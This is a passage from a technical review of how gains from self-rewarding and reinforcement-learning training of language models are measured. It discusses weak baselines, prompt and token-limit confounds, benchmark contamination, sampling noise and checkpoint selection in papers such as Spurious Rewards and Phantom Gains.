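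Two judges can also give nearly the same total score while disagreeing on many prompts. Yorke kept the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fixed and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. The outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again, but the changes largely cancelled out and the overall score moved by only 0.18 points out of 100. These changes matter little when comparing two models' total scores, but a self-rewarding loop learns from individual verdicts, so they affect which answer the model learns to prefer.

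## Comparing against older models and weak baselines

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported that M3, their final self-rewarding model, outperformed several well-known systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, including a version of GPT-4. The leaderboard listed two fixed releases of the original GPT-4, labelled 0314 and 0613 after their dates in March and June 2023.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
| --- | --- |
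| GPT-4 0314 | 22.07% |
| M3 | 20.44% |
| Claude 2 | 17.19% |
| Gemini Pro | 16.85% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 15.76% |

M3 beat the June snapshot of GPT-4 by 4.7 points but lost to the March snapshot by 1.6, so whether it "beat GPT-4" depended on the snapshot. OpenAI's newest model by then was GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's reference model, and the judge preferred its answers to M3's about four times in five.

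The ranking shows that one judge preferred M3's answers to those of three commercial systems on one set of prompts. It is weak evidence for self-rewarding training, because the systems also differ in size, training data and release date. Answer length also affects the scores. Controlling for it later nearly doubled the June snapshot's score, and M3 has no length-controlled score for comparison.

M1, the same model before the self-rewarding rounds, is a better comparator, and it scored 9.94%. But M3 had also trained on thousands of extra preference pairs, and any reasonable set of pairs might have produced some of the gain. To isolate the effect of the model's own grades, the researchers would have needed to train another copy of M1 on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with pairs chosen by a different judge or at random. *Learning from Saturated Data* later ran a control with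 random pairs on maths problems. Comparing M3 with a model of the same size and date, trained on the same data by another method, would also show whether self-rewarding was the best option available at the time.

### The dispute over starting scores

On tests with answer keys, developers usually compare a trained model with the same model before training. This keeps size and original data the same, but a developer can still test the untrained model badly. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this had happened in much recent research. They took seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards, and compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official figures or with standardised results from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most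 of the papers had reported much lower scores than these. In several cases, the trained model scored below the official or standardised score for the untrained model.

Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low baseline scores had ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable prompt, poor sampling settings, a short limit on answer length or a program that failed to find the final answer. Fixing these problems takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's weights, so training should at least beat the corrected baseline.

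Their first example was *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500. One reward required an answer to match the answer key, and another required it to match the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model. A third used only majority answers that were wrong, a fourth required only a filled-in answer box, and a fifth was given at random by a coin toss. The untrained model scored 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* but 64.3% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The papers on two other training methods, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, reported starting scores close to the higher figure, at 63.6% and 64.8%.

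| Reward | Reported gain (points) | Accuracy after training | Gain over a start of 64.3% (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| Wrong majority answers | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Answer box | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |

Using the higher starting score reduces every gain by 14.9 points. The differences between rewards stay the same, so majority vote still beats random rewards by 5.1 points. But random rewards look much less effective, because their gain falls from 74% of the answer key's gain to 47%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9% in the standardised tests, more than any of the five trained versions.

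However, the last column mixes two test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained models' scores, and if it added 15 points to every score, the original gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues accepted that all the models should ideally be retested in the same way, but said that the papers' trained weights had not been released. Their comparison therefore shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, but not that the gains are absent.

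The June 2025 version of the *Spurious Rewards* paper includes a partial test of this objection. Shao and colleagues ran the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers the program could read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
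| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The most successful prompt was the filler text "Lorem ipsum". It raised accuracy by 19.4 points, to within 2 points of the model trained with random rewards. Other irrelevant texts did not always help, so its score was probably partly luck. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post about this result, notes that papers with different prompts can report different baselines, so their absolute scores are harder to compare.

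The researchers then trained the model with each prompt and tested it with the same prompt. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, the trained models reached similar accuracy, although their scores before training had ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. A better prompt raised accuracy much more before training than after it, which supports the critique. The researchers tested only the answer-key, answer-box and random rewards, so we don't know how much the gain from majority voting would shrink.

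The team's conclusion has moved closer to its critics'. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 states that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". It recommends using runs with spurious rewards as controls.

The same correction reduces the best-known results for majority-vote training. In the standardised tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 and 20.7% on AIME 2024. With those baselines, the gains that Zuo and colleagues reported for test-time reinforcement learning fall from 36.7 to 19.1 points on MATH-500 and from 27.3 to 19.5 on AIME 2024. This comparison also mixes two set-ups, but the method looks much better than chance with either baseline.

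### Prompts and answer formats

Chandak and colleagues could only guess at what had gone wrong in each paper. Later studies measured some of the possible causes separately, mostly in models trained with answer keys. Their results are relevant to self-judgement because majority-vote training also depends on a program that extracts the final answer from each response. An answer the program cannot read earns no reward, so training on votes teaches the model the expected format along with anything else it learns.

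In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested how much of a reported gain comes from the answer format. On a multiple-choice science question, an untrained Qwen model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in an answer box. Both answers were right, but a program that looks only in the box marks only the trained model's as correct. Across 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured gain was 30.6 points with such a program, but 9.8 points when the program also read answers in the text of the same outputs.

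Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on maths and tested on multiple-choice questions from other fields. The average gain was 22.5 points with programs copied from public code and 4.0 points with the program that read both forms. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, format accounted for almost none of the gain.

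The effect was also close to zero on free-form maths, where both the trained and untrained models already put nearly all their readable answers in a box. Format alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disputed baseline on MATH-500. The prompt experiment supports this. Assuming the scoring marked every unreadable answer wrong, the untrained Qwen model got 63% of its readable answers right with the default prompt and 82% with the Latin text, so the prompt must have changed how well the model solved the problems, not just how it presented the results.

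### Sampling settings and random seeds

Even with the same prompt, a model's score depends on how the tester samples its answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models and found that changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Developers had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 in their own AIME tests, so published scores for different models often came from different settings. A comparison is unfair if the tester picks a setting that suits the trained model and applies it to the untrained one.

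Changing the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws, moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. The versions used have only 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points respectively. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

Some published gains disappeared in standardised tests. The reported gains for Open-RS, a set of small reasoning models, were 10% to 15% on several maths benchmarks. When the standardised tests averaged results over ten seeds, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from.

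However, a standard set-up does not give every model a sensible baseline. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 3.3% on MATH-500 in the same tests, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. Lyu found that nearly all of the base model's outputs ran to the token limit. A method that only teaches such a model to stop writing could show a very large gain.

### Token limits

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a test with a limit counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Accuracy is therefore the product of two quantities:

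accuracy = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct

Suppose a model finishes half its answers within the length limit and gets 80% of those right, for an accuracy of 40%. If training teaches it to write shorter answers, and it now finishes three-quarters of them and still gets 80% of those right, its accuracy rises to 60%. With a higher limit, the model might have scored the same without this training.

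*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the model finished accounted for 82% of the total change in accuracy on physics and maths problems. On the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit by letting the model finish more often, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. On problems chosen the same way at the 8,000-token limit, extra tokens raised the starting models from 38% to 59%, close to the trained models' 65%.

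Training improved accuracy on physics problems as well as shortening answers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the untrained model finished nearly all its answers within the length limit used in training. In all 16, the trained model's finished answers to physics problems were right more often, by an average of about 3 percentage points. But the trained models rarely solved problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts, and doing so added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang recommends comparing a trained model with the untrained one using a length limit at least as high as the one used in training.

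### Why a random reward can help

A better baseline reduces the gain from random rewards but does not remove it. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and GRPO subtracts the average reward for each problem, so increases and decreases in an answer's probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

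In their experiments, the limit was 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.02 had a ceiling of 0.024. Above the ceiling, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise the token's probability but still applies those that would lower it, so the probability tends to fall back. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens quickly and common tokens never, which over many updates strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped on average, although some runs improved by chance.

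Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python-style code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training strengthened this useful pattern, raising the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. OLMo 2 and Llama models had no such pattern, and random rewards mostly left their performance unchanged or made it worse.

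The same difference appeared when Shao and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but often did not improve the others. However, Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, and Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B.

**Memorised questions.** The model may also have seen the test before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2.0% correctly. Training could therefore raise Qwen's score on older tests by making it recall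 memorised solutions more readily.

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and trained Qwen on them. Rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards had appeared to work mainly because of contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions.

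Their evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not settle the cause. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations, so the gain could disappear even if memory had played no part. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers cannot explain. AIME 2025 is closer to the original tests than the arithmetic is, and its questions are newer than the models. The gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on it, while rewards based on the answer key kept a clear advantage. Shao and colleagues suggest that the new questions differ more from what the model learned earlier, which fits either explanation.

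**Later attempts to settle the question.** *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat questions that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, but the model could also have started getting them right because it learned a better habit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's earlier training data. This would rule out memorised training problems, but the model could still have memorised the test questions.

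*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The prompt can evidently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce, even without a real problem to solve.

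*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists three explanations: clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model. Supporters of the last explanation argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims, including that rewards need not be very accurate and that a single training problem can be enough. Many of the claims held only when the untrained model already did well on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. On harder tasks, training in these ways taught the models little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. A self-judging method that has succeeded only on familiar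 maths problems may therefore fail where the model has more to learn.

### New comparisons of R-Zero and Absolute Zero

R-Zero and Absolute Zero train models without human-written problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a model invents problems and another solves them, with majority votes as the answer labels. In the original version of Absolute Zero, a single model does both jobs and a program checks the results by running code. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with each method against the models they started from, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

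For summaries and stories, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained version, with each pair shown in both orders. A win rate of 50% means no difference. As a check, the researchers also compared the untrained models with themselves.

| Win rate against the untrained model | Summaries, 4B | Summaries, 8B | Stories, 4B | Stories, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 51.7% | 51.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
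| R-Zero | 51.9% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.5% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 56.4% |

The summary figures average five benchmarks, and the story figures are overall scores on WritingPrompts. R-Zero did no better on summaries than no training, while Absolute Zero improved them modestly. Neither method was designed for open-ended writing, which has no answer to vote on or program to run. Both did better on maths, where the 4-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score rose from 68.2% to 72.8% with R-Zero and 76.2% with Absolute Zero. Across three harder benchmarks, the average gains were 1.6 and 3.6 points respectively.

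Wang and colleagues were testing their own rival method, SpyRL, which did best on nearly every measure. They retrained Absolute Zero on maths instead of using its released version, and may not have found its best settings. Their human evaluation is indirect but agrees with GPT-4o's verdicts on R-Zero. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred SpyRL's stories to the untrained model's 80.0% of the time and to R-Zero's 78.5%, which suggests that they saw little difference between the untrained model and R-Zero.

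The maths baselines may again be too low. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, and SpyRL raised this to 93.4%. In Zhou's experiments, an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size scored 93% when it reasoned step by step. The two studies may have used different versions, since Wang and colleagues name Qwen3-4B in their tables but a later instruction-tuned release in their training settings. A better test of the untrained model could remove much of the reported maths gain for both SpyRL and the methods it beat.

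### Gains that survived

Some improvements remained large when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the starting and trained models under the same conditions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems with known answers, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.6% to 83.9%. The trained model also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it scored 15.7%, compared with 0% for the starting model and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned one.

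Two other methods that used answer keys, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 76.9% and 79.4% respectively. But they added at most 2 points on AIME 2025, where the starting model scored 8.7%. Among the models trained from a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR had the clearest gains, 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce improvements that remain when compared with a fair baseline. They do not show this for self-judgement, because all four methods trained on correct answers. For majority-vote rewards, the best evidence is still the 5.1-point lead over random rewards that Shao and colleagues found when they tested both under the same conditions. However, Qwen had partly memorised the benchmark on which they measured this lead.

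### What a sound comparison includes

To show that self-judgement improved a model, a developer needs several runs from the same starting weights. The training runs should use the same problems, number of samples and number of updates:

| Run | What it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| No training, with the best available prompt and settings | What the model can already do |
| Random reward | Gains that come from the training procedure itself |
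| Reward for format only | Gains from answers that are easier to read |
| Self-judged reward | The result of the method under test |
| Answer-key reward | What accurate feedback would have achieved |

By this standard, majority voting did well in the original *Spurious Rewards* results, finishing only 2.3 points below the answer key. Chat has no answer key, so the last run can use human choices or a separate judge instead.

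The tester should then give all the models the same test, with a token limit at least as high as in training. The same program should read every answer, whether or not it is in a box. The tester should choose sampling settings separately for each model, using problems outside the test. The tester should also score the untrained model on the answer that wins a vote among as many samples as the competing method uses. At least some questions should be newer than the models, and the method should work on more than one model family.

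Developers can settle many later disputes by publishing the trained weights and every answer the models gave, as Chandak and colleagues urged. Lyu's re-scoring, for example, needed only those answers, a second program to read them and an ordinary processor.

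## Separating real improvement from measurement noise

Even when the baseline is fair, a higher average doesn't show what training changed. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may solve problems it already could more reliably. It may also get some problems wrong that it used to solve, even though it solves more overall. To tell these apart, researchers sample many answers to each problem. If one answer is correct with probability p, at least one of k answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this probability over all problems gives pass@k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

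Suppose a test has four problems, and three different kinds of training each raise accuracy from 37.5% to 50%:

| Model | Chance of solving problems A, B, C and D | pass@1 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 90%, 50%, 10%, 0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| More reliable | 100%, 80%, 20%, 0% | 50% | 74% |
| New ability | 90%, 50%, 10%, 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Gains and losses | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 50% |

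Only the "new ability" model can solve D. The last model can no longer solve C, which the original solved at least once in most sets of 16 attempts.

Researchers have to estimate these chances from samples. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A before-and-after comparison uses two such estimates, so the measured success rate on some problems will change even if the model does not.

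### Testing a model that has not changed

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with several methods and sampled 128 answers to each test problem before training and after every round. They also ran the same tests on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as a control. Any change in the control's results had to be noise.

The control answered 200 MATH-500 problems twice. On the second pass, it was marked wrong on nine problems it had previously got right, and right on six it had previously got wrong. It picked the most probable token at every step, which in theory gives the same answer each time, but the calculations vary slightly with how the server groups requests. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 results changed between two passes when the researchers sent 64 requests at once, and four changed when they sent one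 at a time.

With 128 samples per problem, the control lost one problem and gained none. Under single-answer scoring, a number theory problem had counted as lost even though the control solved it 89.8% of the time in both tests, and an algebra problem had counted as gained even though the success rate on it fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

Sampling alone does not solve the problem, because the result also depends on the counting rule. Under one common rule, a problem is newly solved if the original model had no correct samples and the trained model has at least one. In its first test, the control failed every attempt at 25 of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026. In its second, it "newly solved" seven of those 25, each with one correct answer out of 128. Such results are easy to get by luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of yielding no correct answers in one test and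 a 47% chance of yielding at least one in the next.

Requiring two correct answers removed all seven cases, but Xu and colleagues found that noise could still produce apparent gains under this stricter rule. Each training run began by testing the same untrained model on AIME, which gave them 11 tests and 110 ways to pair one as "before" with another as "after". Across these pairs, 5.8% of the unsolved problems counted as newly solved under the stricter rule. Under the original rule, the rates for three runs of majority-vote training were 17%, 19% and 36%, all within the untrained model's range of 0% to 36%.

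### The pooled exact test

Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a statistical test. They pooled the 11 test runs of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem, and compared these with the trained model's 128. For each problem, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that the trained model would get at least its observed share of the correct answers if training had not raised its success rate.

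Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it once. The trained model produced one in twelve of all the samples, so a single correct answer would come from it by chance 8.3% of the time. Two correct answers would both come from it only 0.7% of the time. With 60 problems to test, some will show small probabilities by luck, so the researchers tightened the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported improvements to 5%. In one majority-vote run the threshold was 0.94%, so the trained model would have needed at least two correct answers for such a problem to count as an improvement.

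To check the method, they held out each of the 11 untrained tests in turn and treated it as the "after" result. The method reported no improvement in any of them.

### Self-training compared with a stronger teacher

The audit covered three forms of self-training. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that match an answer key. The other two methods rely on the model's own judgement. Majority-vote fine-tuning keeps the solutions that match the most common of eight answers, and majority-vote reinforcement learning uses the same vote as a reward.

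For comparison, the researchers used distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. The solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, and the researchers used the answer key to remove the wrong ones. All the methods used the same training problems, none of which appeared in the AIME test. "Rarely solved" in the table means the untrained model succeeded at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

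| Method | Source of the signal | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved (of 22) | Other problems improved (of 38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority-vote fine-tuning, three runs | Own votes | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Majority-vote reinforcement learning | Own votes | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| STaR | Answer key | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Distillation, three runs | Stronger model and answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
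| Untrained control | None | – | 0 | 0 |

Self-training mostly helped on problems that the model could already solve fairly often, as sharpening predicts. Distillation also improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems. STaR did no better on these than the vote methods, even though it checks answers against an answer key, so mistaken votes were probably not the main obstacle. The model almost never wrote correct solutions to these problems, so either kind of filter had few to keep.

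Distillation raised accuracy much more overall than majority-vote fine-tuning did, so it might be expected to improve more problems of every kind. Xu and colleagues used a regression to separate each method's general effect from any extra effect on rarely solved problems. Distillation raised the odds of success on those problems by a further factor of about 6.8. For majority-vote fine-tuning, the further factor was about 1.2, which could easily be chance.

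The evidence is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Distillation improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference too small to rule out luck. The paper also states that no self-trained model answered any of these ten correctly more than once in 128 attempts, but its results table lists significant gains that would need at least two correct answers. On the AIME 2026 problems, which are newer than the model, distillation again led self-training on the rarely solved ones, six to two, but that difference was not significant either.

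These runs were short, with about 270 updates each for the fine-tuning methods, and used a single model family. The reinforcement learning result is less secure than the others because all three AIME runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one, the votes on the training problems seemed to improve between the first and second rounds, as the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and agreement among the samples increased. Meanwhile, AIME accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%, and 96% of the test answers hit the token limit. The same method remained stable on easier problems, and the researchers did not try other learning rates, so they do not attribute the collapse to the vote itself.

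### Problems gained and lost

AIME can't reveal many losses, because the untrained model reliably solved only eight of the 60 problems. Xu and colleagues had predicted that majority-vote training would do more damage where the votes were less accurate. When they trained the model directly on the AIME problems, about 70% of the votes were wrong, yet it lost none of those eight.

The researchers therefore built a set of 1,163 maths problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. A problem counted as lost if its success rate started at 50% or more and ended below 41%, and as gained if it started below 50% and ended at 59% or more. A problem that ended between these limits kept its previous status. For the control row, the researchers arranged tests of the untrained model as if they came from successive rounds of training, then took the median number of changes.

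| Method | Source of the signal | Problems gained | Problems lost | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | Answer key | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority-vote fine-tuning | Own votes | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| Untrained control | None | 10 | 8 | – |

Both methods raised the average but lost at least 11 times as many problems as the control. The untrained model's success rate on a problem never changed by more than 23.4 percentage points between tests, but 58 of STaR's losses and 60 of the majority-vote losses were larger than that.

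About 710 of the problems started at 50% or more, so STaR lost roughly 15% of the problems it could have lost, and majority-vote fine-tuning lost about 12%. Losses on an ordinary test would be much smaller, because the researchers chose problems near the halfway mark, which cross it most easily. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the two methods lost only one and two. STaR trained only on solutions with correct answers, so wrong labels are not the only cause of the losses. Which method lost more depended on the counting rule and the training run, so the results do not show that STaR is more destructive than voting.

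The distilled model lost the most problems here, 177, but it had also picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the token limit cut off 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%. Accuracy among the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, so the researchers excluded its losses.

### Less variety behind higher scores

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) had already described a related pattern they called self-improvement reversal, in which accuracy on a benchmark rises while other abilities decline. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in repeated rounds of fine-tuning, DPO or both in alternation. They had the models write 50 answers per problem and checked them against an answer key. Any decline therefore came from repeated training on the models' own answers, not from errors of self-judgement.

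Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 72.8% with the alternating method. Wu and colleagues then retested the starting model on the problems that only the trained model had solved. Given 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test was biased towards it. The researchers identified the improved problems from single answers, so some may have changed by chance, as happened with the untrained control in *Phantom Gains*. One of their benchmarks, CommonsenseQA, is also multiple choice, so 64 random guesses would almost always include the right option.

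The loss of variety is clearer. Over the rounds, the answers became more alike in wording and meaning, and the maths solutions used fewer distinct equations. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra to see whether the gains carried over to other problems. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method. DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They attribute this to gains on simple problems at the expense of hard ones, but their measure divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level, so it can rise without the hard problems getting worse. For example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 80% to 83%.

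### Reporting the best checkpoint

Accuracy often peaks partway through training, so a reported gain depends on which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the researchers choose. The 72.8% for Mistral comes from its best round. In *Phantom Gains*, majority-vote fine-tuning reached 60.5% on the 1,163 problems after two rounds and fell to 59.0% after three, while the number of lost problems rose from 59 to 88.

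*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports much larger falls. The reward came from running the model's programs against tests, not from the model's own judgement, and the score that fell was the one training was meant to raise. In one run, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's programs that were correct rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

Lin's main experiment linked ten runs of up to 20 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. Over five such chains, each chain's highest score averaged 37.8%, while the final score averaged 11.8%. The untrained model scored 25.0%, so reporting the best checkpoint would show a gain of about 13 points, and reporting the last would show a loss of about 13. These differences are approximate because the untrained model's score came from a separate evaluation.

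Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result, even when the model hasn't changed, just as picking the best of several answers favours lucky errors. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 25%, and a developer checks it 20 times, each time using one answer to each of 30 new problems. Each check has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will average about 40%. Noise this large can't explain a fall from 81% to almost zero, but it could explain part of the gap between the best and final scores in the shorter runs.

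Stopping early is still sensible if the developer chooses the checkpoint on one set of problems and reports its accuracy on another. Lin also tried a stopping rule that could work during training. It carried the best checkpoint forward and set the length of each run to three steps beyond the previous run's peak. Over three chains, this raised the average final score to 22.2%, nearly double that of ordinary training but slightly below that of the untrained model. The best score at any step in those chains averaged 49.0%.

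### Whether longer reinforcement learning adds new ability

Self-training added little on rarely solved problems in *Phantom Gains*, but longer reinforcement learning might do more. Researchers disagree about this even when the reward comes from an answer key or program tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

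Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model that gives varied answers may hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Making the trained model's answers more random did not close the gap. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

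Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. A difference of one problem is within the noise, but the result led the developers to cancel a longer run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that training seemed to have fixed, and the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate run, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper treats this as a modest improvement in reasoning, though a rise in pass@1 could also reflect greater reliability.

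Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only after sampling one, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight then get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Training on other problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found such losses in a study of 3,000 problems, and prevented many of them by keeping the model close to its original behaviour where correct answers were scarce.

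*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new ability. The researchers trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by applying replacement rules. The harder problems needed more single-rule steps than fit into the 256-token limit, so the model could solve them only by combining steps. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that had never appeared in its earlier training.

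The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required. However, the harder circuits were hard because of the token limit. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others step by step with a higher one.

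Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on successful solutions, the approach that STaR takes. The small model improved quickly and then levelled off. Fine-tuning copies everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes steps that are more common in failed attempts less likely. Two of the three self-training methods in *Phantom Gains* used this kind of fine-tuning and the third collapsed, so its audit cannot rule out gains from longer reinforcement learning.

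Other positive results depend on changes to the usual training:

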